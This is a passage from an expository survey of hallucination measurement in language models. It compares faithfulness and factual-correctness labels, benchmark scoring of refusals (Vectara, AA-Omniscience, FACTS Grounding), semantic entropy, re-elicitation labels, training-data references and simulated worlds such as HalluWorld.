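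In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) argue that most work on RAG overlooks this problem. They surveyed 36 benchmarks published between 2013 and 2025 and found only one, OpinioRAG, that tests whether a system can combine opinions. Two others test whether a system finds different viewpoints, but not whether it finds them in the right proportions. The other 33 rest on the assumption that each question has a correct answer.

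The assumption that more evidence should bring a system closer to a single answer suits a question such as "What is the corporate tax rate?" but not "What do small business owners think of the tax policy?" Collecting more opinions gives a better picture of how much people disagree, but doesn't resolve the disagreement. Agrawal and colleagues therefore want systems to reproduce the distribution of opinions.

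They use the *Wasserstein distance* to measure how closely the documents a system retrieves match the full set. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved multiplied by how far it moves, as in reshaping a pile of sand. Suppose each favorable review of the breakfast scores +20 and each complaint −20, the scores their sentiment scale gives moderately positive and negative opinions. If the system retrieves only the two complaints, 80% of the weight has to move 40 points to match the full set of reviews, a distance of 0.8 × 40 = 32. If it retrieves one favorable review and one complaint, 30% has to move, and the distance is 12. Four favorable reviews and one complaint would match the full set exactly.

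The full proposal has three parts. The first is the distance between all the opinions in the collection and the opinions in the retrieved documents. The second is the distance between all the opinions and what a reader would infer from the answer. This would detect when a chatbot retrieves ten reviews but mentions only the complaints. The third is a penalty for underrepresenting any demographic group.

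To show that improvement is possible, Agrawal and colleagues had a language model label the opinions in each document before the system indexed it. If a post discussed several topics, they stored a separate entry for each. They compared this method with ordinary RAG on an online sellers' forum and on reviews of three hotels.

| | Distance with ordinary RAG | Distance with labeled opinions | Reduction |
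|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' forum | 8.87 | 7.24 | 18% |
| Silverton, Las Vegas | 15.31 | 9.17 | 40% |
| Ambassador, Bangkok | 19.15 | 14.54 | 24% |
| Ala Moana, Honolulu | 12.88 | 6.75 | 48% |

The answers also changed. When asked what sellers thought of the forum's moderators, the ordinary system reported that its search results gave no clear feedback on whether moderators resolved problems. The other system reported that views were "mixed but generally positive", and that several sellers said moderators were the only people who had managed to help them. Each answer could be faithful to the posts its system retrieved, so a faithfulness test could give both a perfect score.

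Five annotators compared 48 pairs of answers about the forum and preferred the system with labeled opinions 79% of the time. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the annotators were colleagues of the researchers and were told to choose the answer that better reflected a diverse range of opinions. Nobody tested whether the answers gave readers an accurate idea of what sellers thought, which is what the second part of the proposal requires.

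The distances also need caution. The researchers compared the two systems using sentiment labels from a language model, and only one of the systems had such labels in its index. They also chose topics that divided opinion, where there is more room to improve. Part of the gain may have come from storing topics separately, which helps a search find posts on the right subject. With one of the labeling models, storing topics separately without opinion labels produced a wider spread of sentiment than the full method. On the forum, the full method also retrieved posts from a narrower range of sellers by business size and experience, although the range was wider among on-topic posts.

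Even a perfect match to the reviews would only show what reviewers think. People who were delighted or furious may be more likely to write a review than people who thought the breakfast was fine. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a collection may be a biased sample of the wider population. "Most reviewers liked the breakfast" is therefore a safer claim than "most guests liked the breakfast".

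Matching the distribution is also the wrong goal for a question of fact. If four web pages describe bixonimania as a disease and one explains that it was a hoax, a chatbot should not tell a patient that sources disagree but most consider it a disease. Real document collections mix factual claims with opinions. Agrawal and colleagues note that a search for shipping rates on a sellers' forum may return both the official prices and complaints about them. The system has to distinguish factual claims to check from opinions to represent, and both people and models often get that wrong.

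## How much does the choice of reference change the result?

Two hallucination tests usually differ in their questions, references and judges, so a gap between their scores has several possible causes. An evaluator can isolate the effect of the criterion by labeling the same answers under two criteria. Valjakka and colleagues did this with 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. In one case, a judge model gave the same 300 answers a hallucination rate of 99% under one criterion and 59% under the other.

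### Two labels for the same answer

The 300 questions came in roughly equal numbers from three datasets that include a short correct answer for each question. TriviaQA has trivia questions, HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite answers based on popular misconceptions. Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question.

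In these collections the reference *R* is the stored answer, which may be a single word. Write *R* ⊨ *c* if the reference entails the claim *c*, *R* ⊭ *c* if it doesn't, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* if it contradicts *c*. Valjakka and colleagues define two labels for an answer, with 1 meaning that it contains a hallucination:

- **Faithfulness label** = 1 if *R* ⊭ *c* for at least one claim *c* in the answer, and 0 otherwise.
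- **Factual-correctness label** = 1 if, for at least one claim *c*, either *R* ⊨ ¬*c* or *c* is verifiable and untrue, and 0 otherwise.

In one example from Valjakka and colleagues, the question is what color the sky is on a clear day, and the reference answer is "Blue." A model replies, "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean." The reference entails that the sky is blue but not that the shade is cerulean, so the faithfulness label is 1. The reference also doesn't contradict the cerulean claim, and Valjakka and colleagues consider that claim correct, so the factual-correctness label is 0.

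The second label depends on accepting "cerulean" as a true description. Like "close", the word has no sharp boundary, so an annotator with a stricter idea of the color could label the reply 1. Most cases are easier to label. The table shows both labels for several answers to "What is the capital of France?", where the stored answer is "Paris".

| Answer | Faithfulness label | Factual-correctness label |
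|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0 | 0 |
| "Lyon" | 1 | 1 |
| "Paris, founded in 1887" | 1 | 1 |
| "Paris, which lies on the Seine" | 1 | 0 |
| "I am not sure" | 0 | 0 |

The labels differ only when an answer is correct and adds something else that is true. Chatbots constantly give such answers because people usually want more than one word.

One annotator labeled all 900 answers for factual correctness, checking each against the stored answer and searching the web when the stored answer didn't settle a claim. A second annotator independently labeled 300 of them, and the two agreed on 271 (Cohen's kappa = 0.81). By the first annotator's labels, 45% of the answers contained a hallucination, with rates of 38% for Gemma, 45% for Llama and 51% for Mistral.

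### Changing only the judge's instructions

Seven judge models then labeled the same answers under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the stored answer contradicts or does not support, and prohibited outside knowledge. Under the factual-correctness prompt, judges were to flag only contradictions and specific falsehoods, and not to flag a detail just because the stored answer lacked it.

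Each cell in the table below gives the result under the faithfulness prompt, then under the factual-correctness prompt. A false alarm is an answer that the judge flagged but the annotator did not. The first two columns of figures pool the counts for all 900 answers, and the last gives the range across the three models that wrote them.

| Judge | Answers flagged | False alarms as a share of the judge's errors | Kappa with the annotator |
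|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% → 48% | 99% → 62% | 0.02–0.31 → 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 71% → 44% | 94% → 47% | 0.19–0.53 → 0.63–0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% → 42% | 85% → 44% | 0.21–0.38 → 0.43–0.61 |
| GPT-5-nano | 58% → 42% | 77% → 42% | 0.39–0.59 → 0.60–0.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% → 35% | 75% → 27% | 0.38–0.57 → 0.50–0.62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57% → 19% | 67% → 9% | 0.23–0.37 → 0.22–0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49% → 44% | 66% → 48% | 0.69–0.74 → 0.71–0.76 |

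Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 in which the annotator had found no errors. With the other prompt it flagged 176, and kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.62.

Two further experiments suggest that the criterion caused most of this change. The factual-correctness prompt was longer and included a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. So Valjakka and colleagues tested a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the factual-correctness prompt with GPT-5-mini. Adding structure did not detectably improve the faithfulness prompt, and removing it did not detectably harm the factual-correctness prompt. They also deleted the extra material from some answers and had them judged again under the faithfulness prompt. The share of correct answers that the judge flagged fell from 53% to 23%.

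GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 differ far more under the faithfulness prompt than under the other prompt. Claude matched the annotator's labels more closely, but the annotator was not labeling faithfulness, so the study can't show which model followed the prompt more accurately. "Blue" entails very little, so a judge that follows the faithfulness prompt literally should flag nearly every answer longer than a few words, as GPT-5.4 did. Claude may have matched the labels more closely because it applied the prompt loosely.

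Another problem with the smallest judges was that they missed errors. Llama-3-8B, told to look for factual errors, missed 117 of the 153 hallucinated answers from Mistral. Its labels give Mistral a hallucination rate of 13%, Llama 21% and Gemma 22%, the reverse of the annotator's ranking. All seven judges had passed a simple check that they could follow the rules, so Llama-3-8B presumably lacked the knowledge to spot the errors. To apply the factual-correctness label, a judge has to know which details are false, and a one-word reference seldom helps with that.

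### Counting shared words

Many studies of hallucination detectors label answers without a judge model by measuring how many words an answer shares with the stored one. A common measure, ROUGE-L, takes the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, divides its length by the length of each text, and combines the two fractions as an F1 score. Valjakka and colleagues list published studies that count an answer as correct if ROUGE-L is above 0.3 or 0.5.

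These cutoffs heavily penalize full sentences. "The capital of France is Paris" shares one word with the stored answer "Paris". That word is one of six in the sentence and the only one in the stored answer, so the score is 2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1), or 0.29. Under either cutoff, the sentence would count as a hallucination.

The cutoffs that agreed best with the annotator on the 900 answers were between 0.03 and 0.07, but their kappa was only 0.40 to 0.48. With cutoffs that low, ROUGE-L's errors were mostly wrong answers that passed because they shared a word with the reference.

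A model trained to recognize entailment did even worse at its normal setting, flagging 96% of the answers, partly because it compared each answer with the stored answer without the question. For example, the stored answer "Paris" does not by itself entail that Paris is the capital of France.

These labels also determine which hallucination detectors score well. A detector that correctly accepts "The capital of France is Paris" would lose points on a benchmark that labels the sentence a hallucination.

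### Stored answers can be wrong too

The accuracy of the factual-correctness label still depends on the stored answer. A claim that contradicts the reference gets a 1 under both formulas, even if the claim is true and the reference is false. If a collection gave Lyon as the capital of France, "Paris" would count as a hallucination under both.

Bang and colleagues report that some of TruthfulQA's stored answers are wrong and that its metrics penalize models too heavily. Its questions have also entered models' training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorized answers. Bang and colleagues also think researchers often mistake TruthfulQA for a test of hallucination when it measures factuality.

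Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators also agreed least on TruthfulQA. They differed on 14 of 99 answers, compared with 9 of 99 for TriviaQA and 6 of 102 for HotpotQA, though the samples are too small to show a real difference between the collections. The answer to a question about a misconception is often an explanation, and explanations are harder to compare than names.

Some stored answers, such as "I have no comment" or "Unknown", don't answer the question. Under a rule in Valjakka and colleagues' longest prompt, any confident, specific claim counts as a hallucination when the reference is of this kind. The rule suits a question about an unrecorded event. But if the question were which of two hotels is more charming and the stored answer were "I have no comment", a model that expressed a preference would be marked as hallucinating, whatever the hotels were like. The longest prompt did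 not consistently improve on the shorter one.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions, avoids many of these disputes by filtering its questions. An automated system writes them from authoritative sources, then removes or revises the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and it removed a question about a copper mine's output at full capacity. Each remaining question should have one short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number. This makes the answers easier to grade, but it excludes evaluations and most contested questions, so the scores don't measure how a model handles them.

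### Vectara's leaderboard

The company Vectara runs a leaderboard on which models summarize articles, and each article is the only reference for its summary. The version it introduced in November 2025 has 7,731 private articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, sport and finance. About half are simple, such as a news article on panic attacks, and half are difficult, such as a manual explaining how a chip starts up.

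The prompt tells the model to use only the information in the passage, not its internal knowledge, and includes the instruction "Do not infer." A summary may be at most a fifth as long as the passage. Vectara's own detector then scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the passage. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries below that threshold.

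In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the harder articles, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. These models are now old, but it would be useful to know why the stronger ones did worse.

One possible reason for the strong models' higher rates is that they add more of what they know. In Ding and colleagues' study of summaries, about 16% of GPT-5's sentences were ambiguous or depended on outside knowledge, and a test with Vectara's rules would probably count many of these as faults even when they are true. Strong models may also write longer summaries, which are more likely to contain at least one unsupported claim. Vectara found higher rates for longer articles, which fits this explanation. Neither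 explanation implies that the strong models' summaries contained more false claims.

A trusted document doesn't guarantee similar scores either. In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the older version with easier articles, listed OpenAI's o3-mini-high with a hallucination rate of 0.8%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that researchers at Vectara built a second judge, FaithJudge, because existing detectors had limitations, and gave it examples of hallucinations that people had labeled. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* lists the same model at 12.5%, more than fifteen times as high. Both tests use a supplied text as the reference, but the second also includes question answering and turning data into text, so some of the increase could come from the tasks.

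### AA-Omniscience and the questions a model can't answer

*AA-Omniscience* gives models no documents and no search tool, so they have to answer from memory. Its questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis, the testing company that created it, kept only questions difficult for leading models. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

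A judge model then puts each answer in one of four classes. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the stored answer is 24.8. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, Jackson and colleagues calculate three scores:

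- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. This is a sensible way to measure whether a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge, but it is easy to misread. A model that answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%.

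The rate can also differ from how often a user would see an error. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It was therefore wrong on 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions.

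The index adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for an incorrect answer. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

### What happens to a refusal

The benchmarks treat refusals differently. Vectara leaves them out of the hallucination rate and separately reports how often a model answered. *AA-Omniscience* includes them in the denominator, so a refusal lowers the rate. In *FACTS Grounding*, judge models check that an answer deals with the request, so a refusal should fail.

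Suppose a cautious model receives 100 requests, gives 60 good answers and 10 bad ones, and declines the other 30. After an update, it also attempts those 30, giving 20 good answers and 10 bad ones. The table applies each benchmark's scoring formula to the same hypothetical answers.

| Score | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers as a share of all requests | 10% | 20% |
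| Hallucination rate, calculated as Vectara does | 14% | 20% |
| Hallucination rate, calculated as *AA-Omniscience* does | 25% | 100% |
| Omniscience Index (higher is better) | 50 | 60 |
| Share of requests passed, as on *FACTS Grounding* (higher is better) | 60% | 80% |

The update makes the model worse on both hallucination rates and better on the other two benchmark scores. All four are calculated correctly. The results differ because the update gives users 20 more good answers and 10 more bad ones, and each score weights those changes differently.

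Something similar happened with recent versions of Claude. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but that its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. This nine-point rise corresponds to only about 18 more incorrect answers per 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.1 also gave about 18 more correct answers per 1,000, so the two models have almost the same index.

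### Where the current rankings differ

Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. Removing questions that a model answers correctly lowers its accuracy and index but doesn't change its hallucination rate, because the denominator of that rate excludes correct answers. The scores on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* give opposite impressions of two leading models.

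| | Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% (highest) | at most about 66% |
| Omniscience Index | 67 (highest) | at most 64 |
| Hallucination rate | about 57% | 4% (lowest) |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | about 12% | less than 2% to at most about 4% |

The approximate figures and limits follow from the published scores. Claude's accuracy is 12 points above its index, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. It fails to answer 21% correctly, so wrong answers make up about 57% of those failures. Because of rounding, the true share could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Gemini's index can't be above 64, since three settings of Claude hold the top places with 67, 65 and 64. Gemini gives so few wrong answers that its accuracy can't be much higher than its index.

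A buyer who wants the lowest hallucination rate would choose Gemini, which fails to give a fully correct answer to at least a third of the questions. A buyer who wants the highest index would choose Claude, which gives several times as many wrong answers as Gemini. The third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer questions it would get wrong, even if it can answer few questions correctly.

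Two tests can also rank models the same way but differ in almost every other result. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the company's internal hallucination test. Artificial Analysis (2026) analyzed the same two models separately, using the original version of *AA-Omniscience*.

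| | OpenAI's internal test | *AA-Omniscience*, original version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 51% |

Both tests show a large improvement, but their figures give very different impressions of how often Astra is wrong. OpenAI's figure suggests an error about once in 24 times. The other test's 51% excludes every question that Astra answered correctly, so it doesn't mean that Astra is wrong half the time. That test's questions were also chosen to be hard, so they are a poor guide to how often Astra makes mistakes in ordinary use.

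### Would accurate names solve the problem?

Differing scores may do no harm if each one has an accurate name. Top speed and fuel consumption rank cars differently, and nobody thinks that one of the rankings must be wrong. Valjakka and colleagues similarly accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and RAG, and they ask benchmark creators to state which criterion their labels follow. Their results also show how much a precise statement of the criterion can narrow the gap between models' flagging rates. The shares of answers flagged by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 37 percentage points under the faithfulness prompt, but by only 4 under the prompt that explained what to do about missing details.

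The names of these measures are often inaccurate. Vectara describes its leaderboard as a tool for comparing "the factuality of large language models", but it measures whether summaries are faithful to articles that nobody has checked for accuracy. Jackson and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for wrong answers to questions about the world, which Bang and colleagues would call a measure of factuality. Both groups define their terms carefully, but their definitions conflict, so a reader who sees "hallucination" in a table of results can't tell which one applies.

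Naming a measure also doesn't help if its method is secret. Forlini found that OpenAI's announcement first gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then as 2%, and then as 4.2% again, within about a day. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available models' performance. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the technical document published with the model gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. The label "OpenAI's internal hallucination rate" is accurate, but outsiders can't tell what the model's answers were compared with or whether refusals counted.

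Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that a score reflects a whole measurement setup, including the model version, how much computing the model may use and how the grading works. He would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score. A useful description of a hallucination rate would also have to give the reference, how missing details and refusals are treated, and the denominator. This description is too long for the measure's name but would fit in a short note under a table.

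Even with a complete description, the buyer still has to decide how much harm an error does. The Omniscience Index assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If it does *k* times as much, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 12*k* per 100 questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon would score at most about 65 − 1.4*k*, given its published figures. Claude stays ahead until *k* reaches about 1.3, or a higher value if Gemini's accuracy is below the upper limit of about 65% used here. Someone who uses the model to find leads and checks each one might set *k* well below 1. A pharmacist who asks about drug doses might set it at 50, and would do better with Gemini, which declines more often.

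## Can hallucination be measured without a trusted document?

Most of the scores so far rely on a supplied document or a stored answer to identify errors, and either can be wrong. Researchers have tried comparing a model's answer with other references, such as its other answers, its training data, or a simulated world whose facts a program records. These methods can reveal guessing, inconsistency and some kinds of falsehood, but none of them can establish a subjective claim, such as that a hotel is charming.

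### Asking the same question several times

If a model has learned when a hotel opened, it should give the same year whenever someone asks. If it is guessing, the years will probably vary. *Semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures this variation. The reference is the model's own set of answers, so the evaluator needs no document. The calculation has four steps:

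1. Ask the model the question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other as a reply to the question, so "1998" and "It opened in 1998" form one group.
3. Work out the share *p* of the answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the sum runs over the groups.

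Suppose ten attempts produce 1998 five times, 1989 three times and 2001 twice. Then *H* = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 1.49 bits. If all ten answers agreed, *H* would be 0, and if all ten differed, it would be 3.32. The evaluator groups answers by meaning because ten differently worded versions of "1998" would also score 3.32 if only the wording were compared. It flags answers whose entropy is above a threshold. Choosing a good threshold requires some questions with known answers.

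This test can't detect an error that a model repeats consistently. If the model learned the wrong year, 1989, from a travel website and repeats it ten times, the entropy is 0. The guessing model gets a worse score, 1.49, although it gave the right year half the time.

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls the errors that such measures are meant to catch *confabulations*. These are answers that a model gives without enough knowledge, and that are arbitrary or conflict with one another when it answers again.

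Suppose the evaluator asks ten times whether the hotel is charming, and the model says yes every time. The entropy is 0, but a model that praises every hotel would get the same score. If the evaluator asks which of two hotels is nicer and the answers split evenly, the entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible for two options, even though neither answer has to be false. Subjective answers are also harder to group by meaning. If a model describes a hotel as "charming", "quaint" and "elegant" in different answers, the entropy is 0 when the evaluator groups the three words together and higher when they are kept separate.

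### Rephrasing the question

Kim and colleagues test whether a model that gets a question wrong can get it right under different conditions. They rephrase the question without adding hints, vary the instructions, and change how much randomness the model uses. Each question that the model does not answer correctly at first receives one of three labels:

- **Semantic illusion**: at least one of the other versions gets the correct answer. The name comes from a puzzle about people. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they readily say two, although they know that it was Noah.
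- **Expressed uncertainty**: no version gets the correct answer, but at least one gets a reply such as "I don't know".
- **Confabulation**: every version gets a confident wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but not expressed uncertainty. They use "confabulation" more broadly than it is used in work on inconsistent answers, because they include the stable errors that semantic entropy misses.

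The test needs a correct answer to compare with, so it does not replace the reference. It helps explain errors already found by using the reference. If rephrasing the question recovers the answer, the model probably has the information, and a better prompt may be enough. If no rephrasing does, the model may need outside information or more training.

The labels describe questions rather than individual answers, so a label can fail to match what the user saw. Suppose a model confidently gives a user the wrong year but says "I don't know" to one of the paraphrases. The question is labeled expressed uncertainty, which doesn't count as a hallucination, even though the user saw only the confident error. If the model instead tells the user "I don't know" and gets the year right on one paraphrase, the question is labeled semantic illusion, which does count.

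Kim and colleagues found that the share of errors that were confabulations depended heavily on the instructions in the prompt. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia and other short factual questions with known answers, using up to 30 paraphrases of each. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When they kept the same models and original questions but added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", the figures were 4% and 32%.

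Luck can also change a label. A model that picks at random among ten plausible years has about a 65% chance of hitting the right one at least once in ten independent tries, and the year then counts as known. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases didn't reveal the answer, but this doesn't rule out lucky guesses. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%. Since more paraphrases can only move questions out of the confabulation category, Kim and colleagues treat the share of questions in that category as an upper limit on what the model can't recall. They recommend about ten paraphrases, which gave labels close to those from all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8).

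They used the labels to re-examine 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The table shows the average share of errors missed by the detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty.

| | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from answer-only instructions | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Labels after adding the "I don't know" instruction | 50% | 36% | 31% |

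These detectors were best at finding the answers that Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucinations. A detector can therefore seem effective by flagging answers that openly express uncertainty, which any reader could notice. The 50% figure is less reliable than it seems, because few errors remained in that category and the methods varied widely.

Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 4% of the confabulations. Some of this gap is expected, since a model that sometimes gets a question right should be easier to correct. More informatively, methods that supplied outside knowledge also did worse on confabulations, correcting about 20%. The most useful signs of uncertainty for detecting confabulations were inside the model, such as patterns in its activity. The model's own words were the least useful, because the wording of a confident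 error shows no doubt.

Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Of these, 40% counted any factual error as hallucination, 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, 21% counted departures from a supplied text, and 4% counted inconsistency within a response. Of the papers that concluded a model needed outside knowledge, about three in four had not tested whether rephrasing would recover the answer. In a survey of 24 first authors, 23 said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

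To apply the re-elicitation test to "the hotel is charming", an evaluator would have to store "yes" or "no" as the correct answer. Suppose a model calls the hotel dull, then calls it charming after a paraphrase. The model would have a semantic illusion if the stored answer were "yes", but might have no error if it were "no". Without a stored answer, the paraphrases show only whether the model's opinion depends on the wording.

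### Comparing answers with the training data

The audit classifies *HalluLens*, a benchmark by Bang and colleagues, under "any factual error", although they judge answers against the model's training data and input, not against the facts. They also argue that hallucination and factual error need different remedies. Declining to answer prevents a hallucination but adds no knowledge, while retrieving a document can add knowledge that the training data lacked.

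Under this standard, Bang and colleagues do not count even a controversial statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. The web pages used to train a model probably include reviews that call a popular hotel charming and others that call it shabby, so neither description would be a hallucination. But if nobody had reviewed a small hotel, calling it charming would be a hallucination, however lovely the hotel was. The standard also allows some false claims, so a model trained on the fake papers about bixonimania, the invented eye disease, could describe the disease as real without hallucinating.

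Even when a developer publishes its training data, as Ai2 does for its OLMo models, someone has to find the relevant passages among billions and judge whether they support the model's claim.

Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute for the training data. For one test, a language model writes 5,000 new short questions from Wikipedia pages for each evaluation, so that developers can't train on them in advance. The questions have to be objective and answerable in a word or a phrase. GPT-4o declined to answer only 4% of them and was wrong on 45% of those it attempted. Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% and was wrong on 27% of those it attempted. In practice, the test compares a model's answers with stored answers from Wikipedia. It would therefore count an answer that conflicts with Wikipedia as a hallucination, even though the answer may agree with another page in the training data and so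 not be a hallucination under their definition.

Another of their tests avoids the problem by asking about things that don't exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse or an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*. The training data can't contain facts about them, so the evaluator doesn't need to see it. In one example, a model replies that Storyhouse has unique collections. Calling the shop charming would also be a hallucination, because the shop doesn't exist. This is one of the few cases in which a subjective claim gets a clear label, but the label depends on whether the shop exists rather than on anyone's taste.

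With access to the training data, a developer can also estimate a minimum hallucination rate without checking any answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* article that revises their 2025 preprint, proves a lower bound for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It uses Alan Turing's idea that, in a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, about a fifth of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and it can only guess or decline to answer.

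For a model at the end of its initial training on text, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them whose question appears only once with an answer, and *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday). *δ* measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the data, which this stage of training tends to make small. With *s* = 20%, 100 million examples and *δ* = 0, the error rate is at least 18%. With one million examples, this minimum falls to about 8% because the third term is much larger.

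Later training can teach a model to decline more often, so the result does not set a minimum for finished chatbots. The proof also assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer apart from declining, which is true of questions about birthdays but not of questions about charm.

### Artificial worlds

In an artificial world, the evaluator decides what is true. *HalluWorld* applies the reference-world definition of hallucination to three such settings. The simplest are gridworlds, small maps in which an agent moves between squares that may contain doors, keys, fire or water. A program records every object and event, so it can label answers about them without human help. The benchmark has 839 questions about 33 of these maps. Another 350 questions are about chess positions, which are produced by playing random legal moves from positions in real puzzles. A model might be asked, for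 example, whether one piece can capture another. A further 529 questions are about long text records of an AI agent working on software in a Linux computer.

The table gives the share of wrong answers for five of the models. GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were allowed to reason at length before answering.

| | Gridworlds | Chess | Computer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
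| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |

A model can do well in one artificial world and much worse in another. Kimi K2.6 did better than GPT-4o in the gridworlds but much worse on the computer records. GPT-5.5 and o3 had error rates of 0.1% and 0.3% on the gridworld questions that test whether a model recognizes what it can't know. On the equivalent questions about computer records, both gave a definite answer 23% of the time when they should have said that the evidence was insufficient. Newer models have since replaced these, but if a result in one artificial world doesn't predict the result in another, it probably won't predict how often a model invents a hotel's opening year in ordinary text.

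Known worlds are better for finding out what causes errors, because researchers can change one thing at a time. In one set of gridworlds, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 28% of the time when the map had no notice board and 42% of the time when it had one, even though the board's text was accurate. In the chess test, adding a line of text that misreported the positions of two pieces raised GPT-5.5's error rate from 0.3% to 4.0%. The evaluator knows that the chessboard is right and the text is wrong, whereas an evaluator with two conflicting web pages usually doesn't know which to trust.

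The labels also become less certain as the worlds become more realistic. Rules determine the correct answers in chess and the gridworlds, but GPT-5.4 wrote the questions about the computer records and rated whether each had an unambiguous answer. Many of the errors are failures to predict, for example, which squares a flood will cover. *HalluWorld* counts any false answer as a hallucination, so it partly measures skill at puzzles.

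A designer could build a simulated town and define a hotel as charming if it has a garden and fewer than 20 rooms. The simulation could then label the claim "the hotel is charming" as true or false without error. The test would show whether a model can apply the designer's rule, but a traveler who dislikes gardens would have no reason to accept the result.

### Labels that experts can revise

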